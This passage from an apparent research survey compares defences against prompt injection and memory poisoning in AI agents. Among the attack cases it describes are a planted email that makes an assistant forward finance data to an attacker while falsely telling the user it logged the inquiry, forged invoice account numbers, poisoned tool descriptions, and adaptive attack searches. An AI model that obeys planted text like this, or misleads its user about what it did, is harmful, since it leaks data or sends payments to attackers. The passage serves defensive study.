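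Keeping the roles typed avoids the problem. An agent that needs to flatten the conversation can instead escape the labels by altering any text in a document that looks like a role label so that it no longer passes for one. Telling the summariser to ignore injected commands was much less effective. When Dabirsiaghi tried Gemini CLI's version of this instruction on flattened conversations, 46–62% of the summaries still attributed the planted text to the user.

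The software can also check the summary afterwards, because it still has the user's messages. It compares each claim that the summary attributes to the user with those messages and with the untrusted text. If the claim is closer to the untrusted text by a set margin, the software relabels it as having no known source. This caught 77% of the misattributed claims and wrongly relabelled 2% of 324 legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82% but wrongly relabelled 9%. Requiring an exact match with the user's words caught nearly all the misattributed claims, but it also relabelled at least 72% of the legitimate ones, because good summaries paraphrase. The legitimate claims came from only four sessions. An attacker who imitated the user's wording might also get past the check.

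The check wouldn't have helped in the rent test. The live Claude Code summaries correctly attributed the false account number to the notice, so they contained no misattributed claim to catch.

### Why Codex looks safe in one study and exposed in the other

Dabirsiaghi measured whether the summary's text attributes planted words to the user. Codex passes typed roles to its summariser, so the summary correctly attributes the planted words to a document. But the words often still appear in the summary. In nine runs with long conversations, Codex's summary kept the planted approval every time.

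Fei and colleagues found that Codex then inserts the whole summary as a user message, including the parts that describe documents. A policy generator that trusts user messages treats all of it as the user's request. Keeping typed roles while writing the summary doesn't help if the software gives the finished summary the wrong role. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also keep the roles while summarising but give the summary the wrong one, while Cline, Aider and OpenHands get both steps wrong.

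The planted text was different too. A false approval works only if it is mistaken for the user's own words, whereas a false account number works even when it is correctly attributed to the notice.

Codex's own reviewer is less exposed than these results might suggest. It works from the parts of the conversation that Codex has kept, according to OpenAI, so compaction affects what it reads. But since 15 October 2026, Codex has told the reviewer that summaries come from the assistant, not the user. Fei and colleagues rewrote saved summaries so that a payment to the attacker appeared to be the user's wish. The reviewer approved 5 of 33 such payments before the change and none of 33 after it. Fei and colleagues didn't test the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which also relies on the user's messages.

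OpenClaw has adopted a similar separation. According to its documentation, when it hands a conversation to Codex, it quotes summaries as earlier context and keeps them apart from the current request. Codex still does its own compaction afterwards.

### The same loss in long-term memory

Agents also lose track of who said what when they save memories. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of conversations to measure this in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. The user makes the claim in one conversation, while in the other it comes from another source, such as a third-party report, and the user never endorses it.

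Seven ways of writing memories were each tested with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gave the unendorsed claim more authority than its source justified. The remaining combination avoided this only by saving none of the unendorsed claims. On average, 18% of the unendorsed claims gained authority, 8% were saved with their source intact, and the rest weren't saved.

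They then gave agents the claim as a memory and measured how often the agents acted on it. Without any record of the source, the agents acted on unendorsed claims 50.3% of the time and on the user's own claims 49.4% of the time, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Naming the source in the text of the memory reduced the rate for unendorsed claims only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the memory could be used for reduced it to between 2.7% and 5.8%, and the agents carried out slightly more of the legitimate tasks.

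The labels in that test were always correct. In a further test, a model picked the message that best supported each memory, and the software derived the label from that message's role. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the completion rate for legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. This method works only if the software still has the original roles when it writes the memory. It also relies on a model to judge which message a memory came from, a step that Louck criticised in defences based on ancestry.

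Knowing who said what isn't always enough, because permissions change. In an example from Cerruti and colleagues, a buyer may order lunches and coffee from a caterer until a manager limits this to lunches. A later accounting record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent adds that category to its memory, then approves an order for refreshments that nobody authorised.

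Nobody attacked the agents in these tests. When a model updated a structured memory step by step, the agents took an average of 27.7% of the unauthorised actions that someone requested. When the model wrote the memory in one go from the full history, the figure was 0.8%. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every third update gave a figure of 4.3%, but used up to three times as many input tokens. These results support keeping the original messages and going back to them, as the gate does, instead of relying on a chain of summaries.

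### A test that would settle the dispute

Dabirsiaghi treats losing track of who said what as a bug in how some agents prepare text for the summariser, and typed roles fix it. Fei and colleagues argue that a check should never rely on a summary for what the user wants, however well a model wrote it. The two studies used different planted text and measured different steps, so they don't show how much typed roles would help against false data.

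An experiment could combine them by using pairs like those of Zhan and colleagues. The same account number would come from the user, a genuine document or a forged one. Researchers would run each version through current agents, varying whether roles are typed or flattened, whether the summary is inserted as a user message or under its own role, and whether the policy is made from the summary or from authenticated user messages. They would record whether the summary named the right source, whether the policy allowed the payment, whether the agent made it, and how many legitimate tasks the agent finished. Each session should go through several compactions because errors can build up.

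If typed roles and a separate place for the summary kept false accounts out of policies as reliably as authenticated messages did, most agents would need only a small code change. If false accounts still got through, checks would need the user's original words. Some tasks should require the agent to act on a document, because otherwise a defence that ignored every document would get a perfect score. On those tasks, the limit on text-only systems predicts that none of the designs will distinguish genuine documents from well-made forgeries unless something outside the text confirms the source.

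## Do the checks hold against attackers who adapt?

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from fixed attacks, which researchers wrote without seeing the defence. A defence can block all of them and still fail against an attacker who studies it and keeps trying.

Narisetty and colleagues describe how another team adapted its attacks to twelve earlier published defences and raised the attack success rate above 90% for most of them. Most of the twelve had originally reported rates near zero. These defences relied on prompts, training or filters. Some marked untrusted text in the prompt, but none used software outside the model to enforce labels or restrict the agent's actions. The result is therefore a warning about test methods, not direct evidence against enforced labels or request checks.

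### Three ways to test a defence

A fixed test runs the same planted texts against every defence. It is easy to run and repeat, and it can reveal that a defence doesn't work as designed, as MemLineage's scripted tests did. But a low attack success rate may be due more to the model than to the defence. *AutoDojo* reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any defence.

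In a hand-adapted test, someone who knows the defence writes attacks against its likely weak points. Such a test can prove that a weakness exists but can't rule one out, because a failed attack may just have been a poor one. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such defences, tested Progent this way, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adapted attack, aimed at the model that updates Progent's rules, succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but the researchers suspect that their rewording also made the text less persuasive to the agent. Progent reduced utility under the fixed attacks from 45.2% to 27.1%.

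In a test with automated search, a program proposes planted texts, observes the results and revises them. It can try far more texts than a person could, but the outcome depends on the attacking model's capability and the number of attempts. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They switched off all defences outside the model and used 100 scenarios in which the attacker wanted the agent to make a harmless but unrelated tool call. When any of three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. When Argon was also the attacker, it resisted 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and the full budget of 320 in 66%.

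Outsiders can seldom repeat such tests. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers keep their attack programs private because of the risk of misuse.

### AutoDojo

AutoDojo is an openly available search program built on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in use or what the user will ask for, and can observe only how often the attack succeeds. For each attacker goal g, a model proposes a planted text x, and the program scores it over a set C of user requests that lead the agent to read the same document:

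S(x) = Σ_{c ∈ C} 1[the agent carries out g in case c]

The model receives the best texts so far with their scores, then writes a new one. After six rounds, the program returns the best text it has generated. It cannot return any of the existing attacks it started from, so its success rate is sometimes lower than the fixed attack's.

The researchers tested ten defences with five models on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, chat and travel settings. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model, with utility measured without an attack:

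| Defence | How it works | Utility | Success of fixed attack | Success of searched attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Plans, with a model judging departures | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Enforces rules that a model writes | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
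| ROPE | Checks where arguments came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program and checks arguments | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard would appear to block every attack in a fixed test, but it did worse under search with newer models. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attack success rose from zero to 10.5%.

The defences that restrict actions held up best. Of these, DRIFT relies on a model's judgement while the agent runs, and the searched attack more than doubled the success rate against it on all five models. The success rate against CaMeL barely changed on any model and never exceeded 1.8%. This would be expected if CaMeL's remaining failures come from gaps in its policies, because a better-worded attack can't widen those gaps. However, CaMeL's low rates came with a large loss of utility.

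A real attacker could probably do better than AutoDojo's search, because the search developed its attacks on Progent and DRIFT against versions that used a cheaper supporting model than the one in the final test. Some of AutoDojo's developers also worked on ROPE and DRIFT, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

Requests that leave the action open, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", were the hardest for filters to protect. With GPT-4o-mini, searched attacks succeeded against the three strongest filters 46–54% of the time on these requests and 4–21% of the time on fully specified ones. With the same model, attacks succeeded against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE at most 11% of the time for every type of request in AgentDojo, partly because Progent and DRIFT often allowed only reading when the request was open. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, searched attacks on open requests succeeded against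 Progent 20.8% of the time. The rates for open requests are rough because AgentDojo has only four such tasks in these settings. On AgentDyn's daily-life tasks, attacks succeeded against Progent 28.5% of the time under search and 31.0% with the fixed attack, even though the agent completed only 5% of its legitimate tasks.

### Judging the action instead of the text

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why filters do badly against attackers who search for wording that gets through. A filter checks whether incoming text resembles an attack, and the attacker can keep rewriting that text. The researchers argue that a defence should check whether the agent's next tool calls follow from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite.

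Their system, RETA, trains the agent's own model to do this in two stages. First, an attacking model learns to plant instructions that work against an undefended copy of the agent. It gets a reward for each success and an extra reward for approaches that differ from earlier attacks, because training on many versions of one attack had taught the agent little about other kinds.

The agent then trains on the successful attacks. It earns rewards for avoiding the attacker's task, for completing the user's task, and for its written reasoning. A judge model checks whether the reasoning identifies any text that tries to redirect the agent and whether it justifies the next tool calls using only the user's request.

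He and colleagues tested RETA against six adaptive attack methods on 40 AgentDojo cases, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. RETA reduced average attack success from 32.1% to 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and from 14.2% to 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. MetaSecAlign, the best earlier defence in the comparison, had rates of 12.5% and 5.0%. On Qwen3-4B, utility under attack was 55.8% with RETA, 57.5% with no defence and 69.2% with MetaSecAlign.

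The strongest attack, a genetic search, still succeeded in three of the 40 cases on Qwen3-4B. With so few cases, its true success rate could plausibly be between 3% and 20%. Training on fixed attacks alone left 20 successes, and adding the varied attacks reduced this to seven. The reasoning and the combined rewards accounted for the rest of the improvement.

Some of the remaining failures show the limits of putting the check inside the agent. The model sometimes wrote that a planted task was untrusted and then carried it out anyway. Ordinary code between the model and the tools could have blocked the call once the model had rejected the task in its reasoning. In other cases, the model refused data it needed for the user's task, such as a detail from a document. A strict version of RETA's second test would also reject the account number on Acme's invoice. He and colleagues didn't compare RETA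 with CaMeL or test attacks through memory.

### Keeping tool descriptions away from the checker

Agents choose tools by reading the tools' descriptions, which outside developers often write. An attacker who controls one tool's description can use it to make the agent misuse another tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Guard, a defence against this attack.

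Before each tool call, Tool-Guard uses a model to make two checks. In the first, the model receives only the user's request, the earlier approved calls and the proposed call, and judges whether the call is a sensible next step. In the second, it also receives tool results, and judges whether the call's arguments came from the request or from something the agent has read. Neither check includes the tool descriptions.

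If a call fails, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list and has the agent plan again, once from each list. The tool stays available, but descriptions on the other list can no longer influence how the agent uses it. In tests with GPT-4o, removing this separation cut utility from 72.2% to 55.7% but left attack success at 2.1%, so the security came from the checks.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, Tool-Guard reduced attack success from 10.3% to zero. Three attacks adapted by hand also failed, but even without a defence they succeeded less often than the original attack. Of two automatic searches for attacks, one never succeeded and the other succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without Tool-Guard. The tests used 97 tasks, so each search had only about 15 successful attacks for Tool-Guard to prevent.

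The design supports placing a check where the suspect text can't reach it. It also shows that PlanGuard and AuthGraph assume tool descriptions are safe. Their planners read these descriptions, though they see no web pages or emails, so a poisoned description could mislead them before the agent reads anything else. Tool-Guard's second check reads tool results and accepts values found there, so it would probably accept the false account number on Acme's invoice.

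### Storing an instruction and acting on it

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) separately measured the two stages of attacks through memory. An agent read a document with a planted rule to copy emails to an outside address. Three sessions later, the user asked it to review stored policies and draft a project update. The attack did not adapt to defenses, but the results show that a low score can easily be misleading.

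Of 29 hosted models, 18 emailed the attacker at least once. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did in 40 runs each, although they usually stored the attacker's address. They almost never sent any email in those runs, because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 emailed the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in five and Claude Haiku 4.5 in six. Small samples were also misleading. GPT-5.5 never emailed the attacker in its first ten runs but did in eight of the next 30.

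Leong also tested six defences on nine open models. Filters on the user's message did not receive the planted rule, and small classifiers processed the document without flagging it. Removing the agent's tool for recalling memories stopped the attack on eight of the nine models. In a separate test, however, attacks on three other models succeeded 32.5–97.5% of the time despite this defence, because the agent could still access the original document.

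A check when the agent writes to memory can therefore stop an attack early, but it misses instructions that arrive by other routes. A check just before the agent sends something or makes a payment works regardless of how the instruction arrived.

### Can an attacker persuade code?

Advocates of labels point out that a monitor comparing a label with a policy makes the same decision however an attacker words the planted text. The CaMeL results support this, since searching for stronger attacks gained almost nothing against CaMeL.

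Critics answer that the code is only as reliable as its inputs. A model writes Progent's rules, and MemLineage and AgentKernel may rely on estimates of influence. Checkers such as Meta's AlignmentCheck read text that an attacker can influence, and that text can mislead them. A mistake in the first label also defeats every later check.

The critics' point weakens the claim more for some designs than for others. CaMeL's tests used policies its developers wrote by hand, and its labels came from software that tracked each value. MemLineage's coarse weights also need no judge. But even a correct monitor will approve the false Acme invoice if its policy treats invoices as trusted, and an attacker can exploit that without any search.

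### What a convincing test would need

Narisetty and colleagues propose testing defences against an attacker who knows the policy and tries to exploit the labels, the users' approvals and any indirect leaks. AutoDojo's attacker knew none of the policies. People who didn't build the defence should run the attacks, using the strongest models available, and report how success grows with the number of attempts. Because researchers are reluctant to publish attack programs, an independent laboratory could keep one private and run it against every defence.

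The number of cases matters as well. If no attack succeeds in n independent cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Leong uses is about

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 40 cases this is 8.8%. Showing that the true rate is below 1% takes about 380 cases, or more if many share the same planted text.

Every reported attack success rate should be accompanied by the agent's utility with and without an attack. Leong's drafting test shows that evaluations also need, as a control, a legitimate task that requires the same kind of action the attacker wants. Tests of memory should record separately whether the agent stored the planted text, recalled it and acted on it. They should also count harm that the policy allowed, which the published scores for FIDES and AuthGraph left out.

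Researchers could settle the dispute by running the same monitor twice, once with labels and policies that people had checked and once with model-generated ones. If search raised attack success only in the second version, the weakness would be in the models that supply the labels and policies. If it raised attack success in both, that would be evidence against the advocates' claim about code.

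## How much useful work do the checks block?

If a security rule stops an email assistant from sending anything after it reads the inbox, no email can trick it into mailing out private data. But the rule also stops it from answering email, which is much of what people want from an email assistant. For example, a user might ask the assistant to open a meeting invitation, which a stranger may have written, and reply "Sounds good, see you at 4pm". The user would have to send that reply by hand, even though they dictated every word.

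Published estimates of how many tasks strong protection blocks range from none to almost half of those an agent would otherwise complete.

### A planted email that waits

*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures both how much protection the checks give and how much useful work they block, using a simulated email assistant with long-term memory. The attacker can only send the user an email. In one run, the attacker disguises the email as a "capability update" with instructions to forward any message about finance to an outside address. The user asks the assistant to read out the unread mail, and the text enters its memory. After up to 100 harmless sessions, the user asks for help with their company's finances. The assistant emails the user's whole message, including the cash balance and revenue, to the attacker. It tells the user that it has logged the inquiry under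 compliance protocols, then answers the question.

The researchers tested attacks on five sensitive topics and four kinds of memory:

- Recent history: the prompt holds all past conversations, and the software drops the oldest text when they no longer fit.
- Retrieved passages: the software cuts conversations into passages of 512 characters and adds the eight closest in meaning to each new message.
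- Saved list: the assistant adds entries with a tool, and the whole list goes into every prompt.
- Mem0: a separate model extracts facts and merges them with older ones, and the software adds the ten most relevant to the prompt.

A search program rewrote the planted email for each topic, memory design and defence, using one training case. The researchers then tried the best version on four new cases, so each attack success rate below comes from 20 attacks.

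Waiting did not weaken the attack. After 100 harmless sessions, it succeeded 80–100% of the time against an undefended Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% of the time against GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory design. The order of the harmless sessions made a large difference. With the recent-history design, the attack succeeded in every case in 14 of 20 shuffled orders and much less often in the other six.

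Jiang and colleagues, who later used this benchmark to test PerMIT, found that attacks on retrieved passages succeeded 80% of the time with Kimi-K2.5 but only 20% with GPT-5.4.

### Four defences

The planted text has to enter memory, return in a later session and cause the assistant to send an email. Das and colleagues tested four defences that each interrupt one of these steps:

1. Save only the user's own messages, and discard the assistant's replies and anything the tools returned.
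2. Save nothing for the rest of a session once the assistant has read the inbox.
3. Limit each memory entry to 80 characters, which is too short for most planted instructions.
4. Track taint, and block sending from any tainted session.

Under the fourth defence, every session starts clean. It becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or recalls a tainted memory, and it stays tainted until it ends. Anything the assistant saves takes the session's current label. While the session is tainted, the software blocks the assistant from sending, replying to or forwarding email.

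Das and colleagues prove by contradiction that this rule stops the attack. They suppose that a planted memory leads the assistant to email the attacker in a later session. That session must be clean, because the software sends email only from clean sessions. But the assistant saved the planted text after reading the inbox, so the memory carries a taint mark. Recalling it would taint the session, which contradicts the session being clean.

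The proof assumes complete taint propagation, meaning that every route from the inbox into memory carries the mark and every recall restores it. Mem0 could break this assumption because its extraction model merges new facts with old ones. A clean session might produce an entry that includes tainted text the assistant itself never recalled, and the software would label that entry clean unless it treated the merge as a recall. Bugs can break the assumption too. Jiang and colleagues found a fault in the benchmark's label check that let through 10% of attacks on GLM-5 in two of the memory designs.

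The table gives attack success after 100 harmless sessions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and GPT-5-mini second. A dash means the defence doesn't apply to that kind of memory.

| Defence | Saved list | Mem0 | Retrieved passages | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 15% | 80% / 85% | 85% / 80% | 100% / 60% |
| Save only the user's messages | – | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
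| 80-character entries | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 30% / 15% | – |
| Block sending when tainted | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The length limit was the least effective defence, because the search program found planted instructions short enough to fit. The first two defences stopped nearly all attacks. A 5% rate means that one attack in 20 succeeded, and that attack may not have worked through memory, since Gemini also leaked data in one of 20 attacks when it had no memory.

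### What an average hides

Das and colleagues measured utility separately for seven kinds of task, with no attack under way. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with retrieved passages:

| Task | No defence | Save only the user's messages | Save nothing after inbox | 80-character entries | Block sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact the user gave | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
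| Recall a fact from very long ago | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall what the user said after opening the inbox | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Send a reply that the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply using details from an earlier session | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Reply using details saved after reading the inbox | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
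| Average | 99% | 89% | 71% | 89% | 71% |

The defence that blocks sending and the one that saves nothing after the assistant opens the inbox both average 71%, but they block different work. The first prevents the assistant from answering the meeting invitation. The second lets it answer, but it forgets whatever the user told it after it opened the inbox. The two defences that average 89% also differ. With one, the assistant fails to recall its own suggestions three-quarters of the time, while with the other it does somewhat worse at several kinds of task.

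To make complete failures visible, Das and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the seven rates u₁ to u₇:

HM = 7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

The harmonic mean is counted as zero if any rate is zero, so both of the 71% averages become 0%. Saving only the user's messages scores 70%, and the 80-character limit scores 88%. The harmonic mean can be too harsh, though. A company whose assistant never sends email would lose nothing from the sending rule, but the rule would still score zero.

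The 71% average task completion rate when sending is blocked may also be too high. Replying with details from an earlier session should require the assistant to read an email and then send one. Das and colleagues expected the rule to block this, but the assistant completed every such task, possibly because some of the test tasks didn't require both steps. If these tasks had all failed, the average would have been 56%.

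Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other models, and the sending rule had a harmonic mean of zero with every model and memory design. PerMIT, which asks for confirmation where the sending rule refuses, had harmonic means of 50–96% with no successful attacks, as long as a model or a simulated perfect user made the decisions. Some of that advantage comes from better memory search. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, PerMIT reached 96% when the perfect user decided, while an undefended assistant that used retrieved passages reached 82%.

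### SPA checks the plan before it runs

SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built to handle cases like the Acme invoice, applies its label checks before the agent does anything. For each request, a planner writes one complete plan without seeing any tool's output. The plan can use only six kinds of step:

- load a stored result
- call a tool
- have an isolated model read some text
- show something to the user
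- choose between two branches
- repeat some steps for each item in a list

The plan can't include arithmetic or other code, so a checker can follow every value through it in advance. Each value and each tool has a confidentiality level C and an integrity level I. A value may go into a tool only if

C(value) ⊑ C(tool) and I(tool) ⊑ I(value)

Here ⊑ means "no higher than". The tool must be cleared to receive data as confidential as the value, and the value must be at least as trustworthy as the tool requires. Steps inside a branch or loop also take the label of the data that controls that branch or loop. Unlike CaMeL, SPA treats a bill payment as untrusted if the text of an email determines whether the agent makes it, even if the user typed the account number.

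After a plan runs, SPA stores each result as an artifact with its label. Later planners see only a description of the artifact's format, its meaning and the request that produced it. When a later plan uses the artifact, the software loads the value during the run and restores its label.

In the Acme example, Tuesday's planner would see that Monday's request had stored the details of an invoice, and would write a plan to load them and make the payment. The checker would reject this plan because the account number came from a stranger, even if the invoice were genuine. The user could still make the payment by typing the account number and amount into the request, because SPA trusts the request.

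When SPA rejects a plan, it ends the request. It doesn't give the planner the reason or let it try again, because repeated attempts could give an attacker a way to influence the plan. FIDES and CaMeLoT both let the planner revise a rejected step or plan, so they may complete some tasks that SPA abandons. But if the only problem is that a value isn't allowed on the user's screen, SPA hides that value and continues.

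### What SPA's label checks cost

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their version that splits each of the 97 AgentDojo tasks into a conversation of two to five requests that build on one another. For example, the user might first ask about a networking event and then for the email addresses of the people invited to it. The agent keeps its stored results throughout the conversation. All the tests used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and each configuration faced 949 attacks on each benchmark.

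| Configuration | Utility, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDojo | Utility, AgentDojo-MQ | Attack success, AgentDojo-MQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label checks off | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks on | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

These averages give more weight to settings with more attacks. When each task is counted once, the checks reduced the number of completed tasks from 51 to 27 on AgentDojo and from 59 to 32 on AgentDojo-MQ.

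The checks stopped only four attacks on AgentDojo that would otherwise have succeeded, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped the rest. All four involved the same banking task. Three would have made unauthorised transfers and one would have changed the user's password. The 0.2% on AgentDojo-MQ represents two attacks scored as successful, probably in error, since the checker had rejected the plan in each case.

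These results are better evidence of how much useful work the checks block than of what they prevent. The label checks seem to add too little protection to justify the work they block, but the attacks planted instructions, which a planner that never reads tool output can't follow anyway. Label checks matter more for false values, such as Acme's account number, which this attack was not designed to test. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that the attack is a weak test of poisoned memory.

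The checks blocked useful work mostly by rejecting plans. The share of AgentDojo runs that got as far as carrying out the plan fell from about 81% with the checks off to 37% with them on. The checker rejected the plan in 53% of runs, usually because the plan passed one tool's output to another tool that required trusted input.

Hiding stored results from the planner reduced utility much less. When Girrens and Wang showed later planners the actual values, with the checks still off, utility on AgentDojo-MQ rose by only 3.4 percentage points. When the result they needed was in storage, planners that saw only descriptions found it 95.4% of the time. An agent can therefore reuse stored data without its planner reading the data, but it has difficulty when that data has to guide an action.

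SPA can also hide the descriptions of installed tools, which protects the planner from attacks like those that Tool-Guard addresses. In this mode, a model invents the tools a request should need, and the software looks for real ones that match. The software failed to find a match in about three-quarters of runs, and utility on AgentDojo fell to 14.1% even without label checks.

Those failures also revealed a flaw in AgentDojo's scoring. Five of the 16 banking tasks counted as complete although the agent had carried out no actions, so a defence that blocked everything would score 31% on banking. This may partly explain why label checks seemed to lower the score by only 6 percentage points in banking but 35 in travel.

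### Why TMA-NM reports no loss

Louck reports that TMA-NM authorised the same legitimate actions as an undefended agent. With SPA, which has a similar rule against acting on untrusted data, the number of completed tasks fell by almost half.

TMA-NM's endorsement route explains some of the difference. It lets the agent use an untrusted value once two independent trusted parties have confirmed it, and SPA has no equivalent. When Louck removed this route, utility fell from 96% to 77% and attack success stayed at zero. That 77% is still about 80% of the undefended agent's utility, whereas SPA kept only about 55% on AgentDojo.

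The tasks also differ. Louck mainly measures utility on legitimate actions for which the benchmark supplies the required confirmations. AgentDojo tasks don't include a supplier register or a bank that could confirm an account number. In a separate test, Louck required two confirmations but supplied only one, and none of the actions went through automatically.

The two studies also score the same event differently. If the agent has to pay a new supplier whose account number appears only on a genuine invoice, SPA rejects the plan and the benchmark records a failed task. TMA-NM stops and asks the user, which Louck counts as the correct result. In Louck's tests, TMA-NM stopped every legitimate action that relied on unconfirmed outside data, while the undefended agent carried out all of them. The reported full utility does not count these interruptions.

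SPA also requires every argument to meet the tool's standard, whereas TMA-NM checks the value that matters most for security, such as the payee. Under SPA, an amount copied from an invoice can therefore block a payment even if the account comes from a trusted register.

In Louck's recreation of Trojan Hippo, TMA-NM reduced attack success from 78% to zero. Across all four recreated attacks, the agent completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks with or without TMA-NM. But these were not the seven kinds of tasks that Das and colleagues used, so the results don't show how much useful work TMA-NM would block in those. Before the agent could answer the meeting invitation, for example, TMA-NM would probably have to ask the user about the recipient, because the address came from a stranger's email.

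A fairer comparison would run both systems on AgentDojo-MQ and have SPA ask the user whenever it would otherwise reject a plan. The checker rejected about 45% of the AgentDojo-MQ runs, so users would have to answer at least one question in each of those runs. Researchers should report how many questions users had to answer as well as how many tasks were completed.

### Four kinds of cost

How much a refused task delays the work depends on whether anyone is there to take over. If a check stops the agent from replying to an invitation, a user at their desk can send the reply in a few seconds, but an agent working overnight may get nothing done until morning.

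Asking the user for confirmation lets a task continue when it would otherwise be blocked, but it takes the user's attention. It can also weaken security, because Anthropic's study of permission prompts found that people who see many prompts stop reading them. When Jiang and colleagues simulated 120 users who shared their approvals, each user needed to give 2.36 fewer approvals on average, a reduction of 38%. They have not yet measured how much work giving approvals would be for real people.

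A model can answer the prompts instead of the user, but it makes mistakes. When the agent's own model made PerMIT's decisions, the harmonic mean was 1–7 percentage points lower than with a perfect user. With a small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, the drop reached 40 points for one of the four agents.

A model raises a false alarm when it mistakenly blocks something legitimate. SPA's refusal of a genuine invoice was not a false alarm, because the software applied its rule correctly. Developers can reduce false alarms by making a judge more lenient, but it will then miss more attacks. Louck tested this with a model that scored memories for signs of malice. At a strict setting, 3.7% of laundered attacks succeeded, but the judge allowed only a third of legitimate actions. The strictest setting that allowed every legitimate action let 25.9% of the attacks through. A judge that compares actions with the user's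 request can do much better. For example, Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks only 0.4% of actions.

Extra model calls take time and money. TMA-NM's check takes about 1.3 microseconds, compared with roughly two seconds for a call to a judge model. SPA's label check also needs no model. ActGuard does use one, and it roughly doubled the time per task in one test. Both the time and the expense should fall as models get faster and cheaper. Refusals are harder to reduce, because even a very capable model can't pay a new supplier if a rule forbids it to use the only account number available.

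### What real task data could settle

The seven kinds of task in Trojan Hippo matter more to some users than others. If w is the share of a user's requests that are of a given kind, and u is the assistant's success rate on that kind, then the utility for that user is

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₇u₇

Das and colleagues looked for public data on these shares and found none they could justify using. They considered a 500-question memory benchmark, but its mix of questions reflects what the designers wanted to test. They also considered a collection of office email in which people replied to about 38% of messages, but those people weren't using AI assistants.

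The paper's three user profiles are invented, and each weights the kinds of task differently. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and retrieved passages, the sending rule has a utility of 90% for someone who mainly wants the assistant to remember things and 72% for a heavy email user. Even the second profile may understate how much useful work the rule blocks, because the two kinds of task that fail completely make up only 27% of its requests.

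Fairly simple data could settle some choices. In the same configuration, saving only the user's messages and saving nothing after the inbox both had an attack success rate of 5%. From the table of tasks, the first is more useful when

w(recall from inbox sessions) + w(replies using details from inbox sessions) > 0.7 × w(recall of the assistant's own suggestions)

A company that runs an email assistant could estimate these shares from its logs and publish them without revealing anyone's messages.

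To compare SPA with TMA-NM, researchers would need more detailed records showing, for each action, whether an important value came from outside and whether a trusted source could have confirmed it. With users' consent, a company could run several checks silently on the same real sessions and record what each would have refused or asked about. It could also measure how long people take to finish refused tasks by hand.

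Silent checks can't show whether people would read the prompts. To measure that, researchers could repeat Anthropic's study with false account numbers on some confirmation screens, without making real payments, and count how many users notice.
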